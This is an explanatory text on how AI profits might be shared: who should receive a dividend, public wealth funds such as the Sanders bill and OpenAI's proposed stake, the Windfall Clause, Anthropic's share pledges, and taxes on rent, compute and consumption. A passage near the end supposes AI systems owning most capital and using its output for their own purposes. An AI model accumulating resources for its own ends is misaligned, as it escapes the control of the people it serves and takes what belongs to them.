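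Nagel and Tan disagree about why equality matters. Nagel thinks its purpose is to justify a government's power to the people it governs, which gives a reason to limit equality to those people. Tan thinks equality should prevent luck from deciding how well people live, and which country someone is born in is also a matter of luck. So someone who defends a national dividend on luck egalitarian grounds needs a further reason for leaving foreigners out.

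### What each person would get

If an American public fund holding AI shares paid out $350 billion a year, the amount each person received would depend mainly on who was included.

| Who receives the $350 billion | Number of people | Yearly payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| US residents | 350 million | $1,000 |
| Everyone alive | 8.2 billion | $43 |
| People living on less than $3 a day | 820 million | $427 |
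| Half to US residents, half to people living on less than $3 a day | 1.17 billion | $500 and $213 |

If everyone alive received an equal payment, US residents would get about $15 billion in total and people abroad about $335 billion. The amount going abroad is roughly 1% of American national income.

$43 would make no noticeable difference to most people in rich countries, but it is about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day. It would probably buy more than two weeks' worth of goods, because the $3 figure is adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. If the whole sum went to the poorest tenth of the world, each person's income for the year would rise by at least 39%.

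A prioritarian would find it hard to defend giving all the money to Americans. If doubling an income is equally valuable at any level, an extra dollar is worth fifty times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $50,000. Even a displaced American translator with $10,000 a year would have a much lower priority than Efua if Efua lived on $1,000.

Americans might say they have a special claim because their taxes paid for much of the research behind AI. This argument appeals to contribution instead of luck, and people in other countries can use it too. Nayebi notes that the value of AI may depend on workers, users, writers, minerals and public research in many countries, so a company's host country isn't the only one with a legitimate claim to its profits. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* supports an American tax on AI companies, payable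 in shares, because the companies built AI from the creative work of the whole world. If that is the reason for the tax, it is hard to see why only Americans should receive the proceeds.

### Ways to share across borders

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that rich countries and AI companies could share: the resources for building AI (such as chips and data), access to finished systems, and money.

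Companies could improve access by charging less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. But cheaper subscriptions don't help people without electricity or the internet, and about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

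Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. The simplest method is for governments to tax AI profits and increase foreign aid. Another is for an international body to buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends around the world. As Dennis and colleagues point out, such a fund would probably be worth most when AI was causing the most disruption. Payouts under Dworkin's insurance scheme, by contrast, shrink when displacement is widespread.

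The economist Hertz (2026) proposes an International AI Dividend Fund. The largest AI and cloud companies would pay a modest levy on their profits or their use of computing power, and the money would go to the countries that automation hurts most. These may not be the poorest countries, since a country with many call centres could lose far more jobs to AI than one where most people farm. Hertz's fund would therefore resemble the luck egalitarian rule that compensates Ana for her loss, while a prioritarian would send more to the farming country.

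Global corporate taxation would give governments their own share of the revenue. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* builds on a plan that more than 140 countries have negotiated through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Pillar One of that plan would let countries tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are. It covers a quarter of profit above 10% of revenue. Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million.

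The AI company in the earlier example has revenue of $40 billion and a profit of $22 billion. Its residual profit is $18 billion, so countries would share the right to tax $4.5 billion. A country whose customers provide 10% of the company's revenue could tax $450 million of that amount. At a rate of 20%, it would collect $90 million.

Windfall Trust would raise the share that countries can tax in this way from 25% to as much as 50%, which would double the country's revenue to $180 million. It would also raise the minimum tax, perhaps to 25%, and roughly estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion more a year from large companies of all kinds.

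This would be a large improvement for countries with many paying customers. Google, for example, pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. But Pillar One allocates taxing rights based on spending, so a country whose people can't afford AI would get almost nothing from it. France would gain much more than Chad. A luck egalitarian would want to add a fund that pays according to need.

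### What stands in the way

The United States is the main obstacle to the tax plan. Windfall Trust reports that Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections, and that Pillar Two will go ahead without covering American multinationals. Most of the companies people want to tax for this purpose are American.

Foreign aid has a similar problem. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on it, but only five of 31 OECD countries spent more than that in 2023. Sending $335 billion of the fund's payout abroad would by itself take the United States past the target. Voters might well prefer no fund at all to one that did this. An egalitarian could reasonably support a national dividend as the best available plan, while still thinking it unfair to people abroad.

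Dennis and colleagues also worry that a country that came to rely on American AI systems might have to accept American demands to avoid losing them. Sharing the technology could also help people misuse it, which is one reason to share money instead. But a corrupt government might keep the money, while paying citizens directly would let outsiders decide how to distribute wealth inside someone else's country.

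Governments may have selfish reasons to share. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer benefits in return for international agreements on AI. This might make sharing much more likely, but the benefits would tend to go to countries whose cooperation the United States needs, which are often not the poorest.

### Later generations and AI systems

People don't choose when they are born either, so luck egalitarians have to consider whether to spend the $350 billion now or save some of it. If the American fund reinvested one year's payout at 4% above inflation, it could pay each US resident about $40 every year from then on, instead of $1,000 once. Saving seems fair if AI profits are likely to fade, because otherwise people born later would miss out. But if AI makes future people much richer, saving takes money from Ana to help people who will be better off than she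 is. Saving also makes more sense in a rich country than in a poor one, where a child who goes hungry now can't wait for the returns. One compromise would be to spend enough to meet urgent needs and save the rest until it is clearer how long the profits will last.

AI systems might one day have claims to a share of the surplus. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some future digital minds could have interests that matter morally, and could even gain more well-being than humans from the same resources. A prioritarian or luck egalitarian who accepted this would have to count those minds among the people sharing the surplus. An AI system would need to be able to fare well or badly to have such a claim, even if it had produced the wealth, and nobody knows whether any current system can. Equal shares would also be hard to maintain, because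 digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. If companies made 8.2 billion copies of a mind with a full claim, the payment of $43 to everyone alive would fall to about $21. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that societies may need to limit the creation of such minds, since otherwise whoever made the most copies could take most of the money.

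## Judging plans for public ownership of AI companies

Many of the plans that politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026 would make the public a part-owner of AI companies. Most rely on a **public wealth fund**, a publicly owned pool of shares whose returns go to citizens or public services. The most detailed American plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026.

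Under the bill, large AI companies would pay a tax in shares instead of cash. Each would issue enough new shares to the government to give it half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If some shares carry extra votes, the government would get half of those too. Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but a company that later issued more shares, whether to raise money or to pay staff, would have to give the government the same number.

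The tax would apply to any company with AI sales of more than $200 million a year. These include sales of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, large data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robots. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, so that the public would own half of only that part. Read literally, this rule would stop Microsoft from owning a share of OpenAI while selling office software.

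The shares would go into a fund run by a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The President would choose the members from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on payments to individuals or on services such as health care and housing.

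Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* in June called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

### Could the fund pay everyone $1,000?

Senator Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since paying out 5% of $7 trillion each year would provide $350 billion, or $1,000 for each of about 350 million people. But a half share of the companies would be worth $7 trillion only if the companies were worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion before Anthropic listed its shares, so most of the value would have to come from other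 companies, such as chip makers and owners of data centres.

Sanders told reporters that the cash would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. The company in the invented example could afford its part. It is worth 220, so 5% of the fund's half is 5.5, and half of its yearly profit is 11. Anthropic and OpenAI could not afford theirs, because both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026.

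The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that if AI companies pay no dividends, the government can raise money only by selling its shares. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would have half as many after about 14 years. Under the Senate bill, no payment may require a sale, and Roll Call reports that the fund couldn't sell shares at all. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose proposal inspired the bill, expected regular sales. Without sales, the payments would probably be far below $1,000 for years.

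Critics also warn that AI companies may be overvalued. Sanders's office replies that if share prices fall, the companies, not the government, bear the losses. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if all AI companies lost as much value as PitchBook calculated Anthropic would with low margins, a $1,000 payment would shrink to between $190 and $300, hurting families who had come to rely on it.

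Falling share prices would matter less if they meant that AI had disappointed, because fewer people would then have lost their jobs to it. Korinek and Lockwood see shared ownership as a kind of insurance because it pays most when AI succeeds. The insurance fails if AI succeeds and competition wipes out the profits. If rivals forced the invented company's price down to 24, translators would still lose their customers, and the fund would receive only half of a normal return.

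### What the tax takes from founders, staff and savers

The bill doesn't try to separate luck from earnings. In the example, the fund would receive 11 of the 22 in yearly profit, 3 from the normal return and 8 from the rent. The private owners would keep 11, more than the 6 they need. But if the profit were 10, they would keep 5, and investors who expected this would have put their money elsewhere.

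Investors who put 50 into each of four companies needed 210 back from the one that succeeded. Under the bill, that company would have to be worth 420, because the fund takes half of it but no share of the ones that failed. A 50% levy suited the hundred investors with exclusive offers only because each offer was worth exactly twice its price.

The tax on later share issues could do more harm than the original tax. Suppose a company sells new shares for 20 to build a data centre and must give the fund the same number of shares for nothing. If the data centre adds 20 to the company's value, the fund gains 10 and the earlier private shareholders lose 10. Those shareholders break even only if the data centre adds 40. If the company used its own profits, the fund would pay half the cost, and the private shareholders would break even if the data centre added 20. AI developers have relied heavily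 on new investors, so this rule would discourage many projects that are worth more than they cost.

Every existing owner would lose the same fraction. The founder who borrowed against the family home would lose half, and so would the famous researcher who could always have gone back to a well-paid job. The engineer who gave up $100,000 in pay for her shares would lose the same fraction as the colleague who received them as a bonus. A luck egalitarian would want to take more from the researcher and the colleague, but to do this the government would need to know what each person had risked.

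Passive holders would fare worse than some founders. If the founders of the example company sold it to a pension fund just before the tax, they would escape the tax and the fund's savers would lose 110. Anthropic's shares were not traded on a stock exchange when Sanders introduced his bill, but they have been since November, so the longer Congress waits, the more of the tax will fall on people who paid full price. The bill would also cover chip makers, which many savers already own through index funds.

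The payments would make up for small savers' losses. Each resident's equal part of a $7 trillion fund is worth $20,000. Someone with $30,000 of AI shares would lose $15,000 but gain overall if the fund did pay about $1,000 a year. Someone with $100,000 of AI shares would lose $50,000. If she is a retired teacher who saved for forty years, most of the money she lost would have come from option luck or thrift. She would also have fewer years than a child to collect the payments.

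Defenders of property would object to taking half of a company without paying for it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The case helps show that a tax needn't be paid in cash, but not that a 50% tax on fortunes people have already made is fair.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also say the public is owed something for its data, because the models would be worthless without it. The bill's findings go further and accuse a small group of oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" people's creative work. If theft is the reason for the tax, a company that bought its books should pay less than one that pirated them, and the writers whose books were pirated should receive more than other people. But under the bill, both companies would give up half their shares, and a novelist whose books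 they copied would get the same as everyone else. People abroad would get nothing, although AI companies took their training data from all over the world, as Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* objects.

### Who would vote the public's shares?

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block decisions at shareholders' meetings but couldn't pass them alone. It would also appoint representatives to each company's board. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, and could do so even when this cost the shareholders money.

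This partly meets Anderson's concern about domination, because Dana could no longer run her company as she liked. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months, and the President could dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But ordinary people would have no direct vote. A worker dismissed for criticizing the company that employs the whole town would have to hope that the commission took up her case.

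The main objection is that the government would own the companies it regulates. Suppose regulators delay a dangerous model, and this lowers the value of AI companies by 10%. Under the Sanders plan, everyone's yearly payment would fall by $100, so voters would have a reason to oppose the delay. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that ownership would give the government a reason never to let AI companies fail. The bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with ordinary taxes.

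One reply to the conflict-of-interest objection is that the government already has a financial interest in company profits because it taxes them. Avi-Yonah recounts the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21% corporate tax makes the government something like a partner with a 21% share. But a half share of what is left after that tax would raise the public's portion of profits to 60.5%, so the conflict of interest would be about three times as large.

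Avi-Yonah also worries about the opposite pressure. If a model the government partly owned did serious harm, voters might blame politicians for not stopping it. He would prefer the government to hold a "golden share", a single share with special powers over important decisions, like the one it has in US Steel. A golden share would leave the founders' and savers' money alone and give the government more control than half the votes would. But it would give Ana nothing to live on, so it could only supplement a plan for sharing wealth.

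Owning half of every large AI company might have an advantage over a golden share in a single company, because the owner could ask all the rivals to delay a product for safety tests, so that none lost customers to the others by waiting. But the bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates competitors. That rule protects customers from a cartel, but it might also prevent a joint delay for safety.

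### Is AI like Alaska's oil?

Sanders and his supporters often point to the Alaska Permanent Fund. Oil companies pay the state royalties for drilling on its land, and since 1976 the state has invested part of the money. The fund now has more than $89 billion in assets, according to the summary Sanders published with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It paid each Alaskan $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

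Those figures suggest that such payments may not be stable. The 2025 payments came to less than 1% of the fund's value because the state legislature decides each year how to divide money between the payments and public services. Sanders would leave Congress with the same choice.

Alaska shows that a public fund can pay everyone a dividend for decades, but the state's claim to oil money is simpler than a government's claim on AI companies. The oil lay under state land, so the state could set its terms before anyone drilled, and companies that disliked the royalty could go elsewhere. Unlike oil, AI models are made by people, including some whose shares the government would take. Left-libertarians can therefore endorse Alaska's fund without endorsing a tax on AI companies, though they might ask why only Alaskans benefit.

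The better comparison is between oil and the public knowledge and data that go into AI. Even then, a royalty pays for the resource and leaves the rest of the business to its owners. If we accept the Shapley value as a measure, public knowledge contributed 6 of the rent of 16 in the example, while Sanders would take 11 from the company. Someone who agrees with Van Parijs that people have equal claims to the opportunities created by inherited technology could defend taking 11 or more. But this argument is about opportunities and would also apply to other very profitable industries.

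A British proposal is closer to Alaska's arrangement. Liam Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private wealth. Byrne is a member of parliament, but his idea isn't government policy. He points out that companies want to build data centres in Britain but are short of electricity, and that Microsoft has been offered grid connections as late as 2033.

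Suppose an early grid connection is worth 3 to a company, and the government offers one in return for shares worth 2. The company gains 1 and can refuse, so nobody has taken its property. The government also doesn't have to decide whether the founders were lucky or deserving. But when one company jumps the queue, others may wait longer, such as the builder of a housing estate. The fund would also get shares only by selling access to things the public controls, so it would miss the profits of companies that serve British customers from data centres abroad.

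Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* proposes a similar Citizens' Ownership Fund, to which companies that benefit from public research and universities would contribute a modest number of shares. One version would make this a condition of using national computing facilities, a trade like Byrne's. Another would require it through regulation of the largest AI companies. A company couldn't refuse that without giving up its business, so it would work more like a small version of Sanders's tax.

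### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a set of ideas for discussion, includes a Public Wealth Fund. AI companies would provide some of the money. The fund would invest in a wide range of companies, including ones that use AI, and give every citizen a stake in their growth. It would therefore be less exposed than Sanders's fund to a fall in AI shares, and would also benefit if most of the gains from AI went to the firms that use it.

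In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks about giving the US government part of the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5% was worth $42.6 billion. The yearly payment would be tiny:

| Public stake | Value | 5% payout | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every large AI company, as estimated by Sanders | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 |
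| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

The second row matters because OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give up similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. That month, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed such a stake with the White House.

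In June, President Trump said that stakes in AI companies would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*), but $6 a year, or even $100, would not do that. In an interview published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalizing the leading companies but said "I might" when asked about taking shares, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). He mentioned the government's stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion. The talks with OpenAI had not led to a deal by then, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios.

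Because OpenAI offered the stake, a follower of Nozick could accept it as a gift. A 5% stake would take 1.1 of the 22 in the invented example, far less than the rent, so it shouldn't deter investors. It would also treat founders and pension savers alike, though this hardly matters for a stake that small.

The worry is that OpenAI might get friendlier treatment in return. At the time of the talks, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. If friendlier treatment raised the company's value by 10%, its shareholders would be about $38 billion better off even after giving away 5% of the company. An increase of 5.3% would cover the cost of the gift. The public would then have sold part of its protection for $6 a head rather than received a share of the surplus. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies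 may want the government as a part-owner to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this kind of deal corruption, and expect it to give the public shares without votes, on terms a later administration could cancel. They think a tax passed by Congress would be better for companies too, because the rules would be the same for all of them and harder for a president to change. The accusation of corruption is unproven, but voters can read the Sanders bill, while a private negotiation is hidden from them.

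### Capital accounts and universal basic capital

A fund keeps the shares in public hands. **Universal basic capital** gives each person an income-yielding ownership stake, often held in a personal account. Saunders's *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved from supporting cash payments to supporting this kind of ownership.

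Who benefits depends on the kind of account used. Axios mentions that OpenAI's stake might go into Trump accounts, the savings accounts that Congress created for children in 2025. Ana, who lost her job to a machine, would receive nothing unless she had children, and even then she couldn't use the money to pay her rent. Anthropic has suggested "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Of these plans, only Anthropic's would treat Ana differently from Chen.

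Giving people accounts because their jobs are at risk is an ex ante policy, so two translators would get the same amount even if only one later lost her work. The other would have the good luck to keep her job and would get the account as well. A well-paid lawyer might also get priority over a cleaner, since AI can do more of the lawyer's job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that long-term income support may also be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and a luck egalitarian should agree.

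*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a simple economic model to compare universal basic capital with other policies. In this model, production needs physical machines and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. While people are essential for some tasks, wages remain a large share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, machines become the scarce input, because AI software can be copied onto any available computer or robot. In the long run, almost all income goes to the machines' owners, and the share going to AI software shrinks towards zero.

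If this is right, a stake in OpenAI could be the wrong asset for the public to own. Sanders's bill, which includes chips, data centres and robots, would do better, as would a broad fund that owned machines throughout the economy.

In the model, paying everyone the same amount doesn't by itself narrow income gaps, just as the equal dividend left Ana 6 behind Chen. The gaps narrow only if the money comes from people with more capital. A high enough tax on capital income, paid out equally, can in principle produce the same incomes as spreading the ownership of capital. Growiec and colleagues suspect ownership would work better in practice, because under a tax owners would still have the power and motive to hide their income, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. But the model leaves out how investors and savers would react, so it can't show whether 5%, 20% or 50% is the right public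 stake. Growiec and colleagues also think either policy would work better if countries cooperated, since capital can move between countries.

They argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or inequality will return. A ban on sales would be a problem for Ana, who may need $20,000 this year much more than $1,000 a year for life. It would also bother luck egalitarians who want people to live with their own choices. If Ben sells his stake and gambles away the money, they might say that his later poverty is option luck. But his daughter, who had no part in that choice, would grow up without the income that other children's parents still had. Giving every newborn a fresh stake, locked until adulthood, would let Ben make his mistake without passing it on to her.

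## Judging windfall pledges, AI taxes and data dividends

A plan can also share what AI companies earn without changing who owns them. Companies can promise part of their profits in advance, governments can tax the companies, and people can charge for the data that went into the models. We can judge each plan by what it takes and from whom, who gets the money, and how it might fail.

### The Windfall Clause

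O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out the first detailed promise of this kind. A **windfall clause** is a company's advance promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. AI companies would sign it as a binding contract before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The rates work like income tax brackets, except that the brackets depend on how a company's profit compares with the output of the whole world:

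| Part of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The first bracket ends at $268 billion and the second at $2.68 trillion. The company gives away 1% of the $2.412 trillion in the second bracket ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. If ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49 a year.

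World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120 billion. The company in the invented example makes $22 billion, so it would owe nothing. A company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe only $8.8 billion.

Under the schedule, the total given away also depends on how profit is divided among companies. Five companies that each made $1 trillion in 2060 would give away $36.6 billion between them, far less than one company that made $5 trillion. People who had lost their jobs to AI would need the money just as much in either case. A single company could also split into five to reduce its payment, unless the contract ruled this out.

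The clause is cheap to sign because such profits are unlikely. Assuming a 1% chance of the profit in the example, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present value of the expected cost at about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The low expected cost matters legally because American directors must act in their company's interests, and courts judge their decisions by what they could know at the time. Facebook's 2005 grant of share options to Mark Zuckerberg is a similar case. Investors had valued the company at about $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually brought him $5.3 billion before tax, but they were worth little when the company granted them.

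Luck egalitarians have reason to like the clause's timing because, like the levy on the hundred investors' winnings, it takes money only from winners, who know the rates before they start. But that levy was set high enough to remove the advantage of favourable odds, while the clause leaves the company in the example with 90% of its profit, however lucky its founders were. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies that sign to stay competitive with those that don't, which is a reason for low rates but is unrelated to what the founders deserve.

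The money would benefit humanity broadly, so Efua could have as strong a claim to it as Ana, which is the clause's main advantage over a national tax. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but a company can sign a clause without the support of a majority of voters. They worry that a company could use accounting tricks to shrink its reported profit, or break the contract, and they think careful drafting would prevent only some of this.

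### Collecting from a very powerful company

In 2025, Huang and Manning listed the windfall clause among the plans that powerful owners could evade. Supporters can answer that companies would sign years before they became so powerful, but someone would still have to collect the money later. A company with an annual profit of $5 trillion would make about as much as the US federal government now collects in a year, and could afford a long court fight.

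Huang and Manning's ideas for spreading ownership early include an AI bond, a British proposal that would pay citizens who buy it a fixed return plus a dividend from AI. A luck egalitarian would point out that Ana can't buy bonds if she has no savings. Huang and Manning also accept that a basic income could spread power if it started early enough for people to buy technology and learn to use it.

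The clause left open who would hold the money. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to everyone on earth, pay the most economically vulnerable people first and eventually guarantee everyone a minimum income. The nonprofit began turning the project into a separate organization in late 2024. Since then the Windfall Trust has published advice for governments, such as the policies collected in its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, and it wants to help countries prepare for economic disruption. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the organization as a "policy accelerator". This work may do more good than a fund with no money, but it doesn't give anyone a claim to a payment.

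### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic has pledged shares instead of profits. By November 2026, it had put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares were worth about $74 billion. The Windfall Clause would have raised nothing from Anthropic because it was making a loss. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline, but it doesn't have to.

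If the fund spent 5% of its value a year, it would pay out $3.7 billion annually, or about $4.50 for each of the 820 million people living on less than $3 a day. Anthropic hasn't said when the payments will start or who will choose the recipients. The fund is a limited-liability company (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*). A private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, but this fund can delay payments indefinitely. It can also make payments to individuals that an ordinary charity can't, so Anthropic could use it to send Ana a cheque.

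Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, a larger fraction than the half that Sanders's bill would take. At the public offering price of $83 a share, the pledge is worth $112 billion, which would leave them with about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. But Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

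### Can a gift discharge a duty of justice?

Suppose I owe you $100. If I hand it to you and call it a present, you have your money, and it hardly matters what I called it. If I give it to a food bank instead, I have been generous, but I still owe you. If I say that I may pay you one day, you can't plan on the money or demand it, so I haven't given you what you are due, even if I do pay in the end.

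So a gift can fulfill a duty of justice if the right people get the right amount and can rely on getting it. Whether the founders' gifts would do this depends on what the founders owe. The duty Berkey describes, to pass windfalls on to the unjustly badly off, leaves the giver a lot of choice, so gifts to good charities could meet it. These could include gifts like those from the $50 million Anthropic pledged in November to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter.

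They would not repay a novelist whose book the company had used without a right to it, or help Ana if she lived in Ohio. A luck egalitarian thinks Ana has a claim on fortunate people in general, so no founder has to compensate her alone. But if each fortunate person picks a favourite cause, Ana may get nothing, even if they are all generous.

The amount raises a similar problem, because founders who decide how much they owe are judges in their own case, though they may well judge generously. A follower of Nozick would say that they owe only compensation for any wrongs, and that giving 80% is therefore pure generosity. If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's duty to share can't be enforced, a voluntary pledge would be the proper way to meet it.

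Anderson's concern would remain however large the payments were. If Ana lives on payments that the founders can stop, she has a reason not to criticize them. A company could answer much of this objection by making its pledge binding and letting outsiders choose the recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the distributors to be accountable and legitimate, but also wanted AI developers to feel comfortable signing. These aims would conflict if the developers insisted on controlling the money.

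### Taxing rent without taxing risk

A tax doesn't depend on the founders' goodwill, but it can deter investment. To avoid this, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing rent where possible. In theory, a cash-flow tax can target rent. Under such a tax, companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once, can't deduct interest, and receive money from the government when they make a loss.

The investors who put 50 into each of four AI companies, expecting three to fail, needed 210 back from the fourth. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, the government refunds half of the 200 they invested, so they have only 100 at stake. If the successful company returns 210, the government takes 105 and the investors keep 105, which gives them the 5% they needed. The government also earns only 5% on the money it put in, which is right because there was no rent to tax. If the company returns 310, the government takes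 155. The extra 50 is half of the rent of 100.

The refunds are the difficult part because the government would have to send money to failed AI companies, including badly run ones, and some owners would invent costs to claim more. If companies could only deduct losses from later profits, those that failed would get nothing, and the tax would again fall partly on risk.

Rent isn't the same as luck either. Two founders may each earn a rent of 16, one through years of brilliant work and the other by stumbling on a method that worked, and both would pay 8. Mulligan would see less of a problem with this, because he thinks people don't deserve their economic rents. A luck egalitarian who counts hard work as a choice would want to tax the lucky founder more.

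Companies can also move their rent to low-tax countries, for example by having a subsidiary there own the AI model and charge the rest of the group for using it. According to estimates reported by Windfall Trust, such profit shifting costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. One country's tax on AI rent might therefore raise much less than expected unless other countries cooperated.

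### Taxing AI use, computing power and capital income

Other taxes don't require anyone to measure rent. A token tax applies to the output of AI models, which companies often price by the token, a short piece of text. A compute tax falls on chips and data centres. A tax on capital income takes a share of all profit, including the normal return.

The invented company shows how these taxes differ. At a price of 40, it has costs of 18, a normal return of 6 and a rent of 16. At the competitive price of 24, it has no rent. Suppose all its users are consumers and it spends 10 of the 18 on computing power.

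| Tax | Raised at a price of 40 | Raised at a price of 24 | What happens at a price of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of rent | 8 | 0 | Nothing changes |
| 50% of all profit | 11 | 3 | Investors get 3 of the 6 they need |
| 20% of computing costs | 2 | 2 | Investors get 4 of the 6 they need |
| 10% on top of users' spending | 4 | 2.4 | Users pay, and investors still get 6 |

Investors whose returns are too low will stop building data centres until the price rises, so users end up paying the second and third taxes too. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood think compute taxes and robot taxes are poor ways to raise money while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They would apply a token tax only to consumers, since taxing business use would make other products more expensive to produce.

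The tax on AI spending still raises money after competition has removed the rent. It reaches the users' surplus, which no ownership plan can. It is also harder for a company to escape by moving, because it depends on where users live, not where the company books its profits. But it has little to do with luck. In a survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, income made only a small difference to how much users valued AI, so a poor student might pay as much as a rich lawyer. If the government shared the revenue equally, anyone who spent less than average on AI would get back more than they paid, but many of those people would be well off.

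Korinek and Lockwood prefer broader taxes on consumption if AI replaces most workers, because governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of national output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when workers get 60% of all income, but only 18% when they get 20%.

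A constant tax on consumption is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the wealth people already have, since they pay when they spend it. It would reach the founders who sold their company to a pension fund before a rent tax began. If they spend the 160 they received for future rent, and the tax adds 25% to prices, they get goods worth 128 and the government gets 32. But the retired teacher who saved for forty years pays at the same rate. And a founder who never spends his fortune pays nothing on it, and his shares still give him control of the company.

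Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing the normal return may help when governments can't raise consumption taxes far enough. They consider an economy in which AI systems own most of the capital and use its output for their own purposes. A consumption tax would then miss most of what the economy produced, and governments would have to tax the capital itself. They compare this tax to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, the rate at which people are commonly thought to discount the future.

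### How capable must AI be to fund a basic income?

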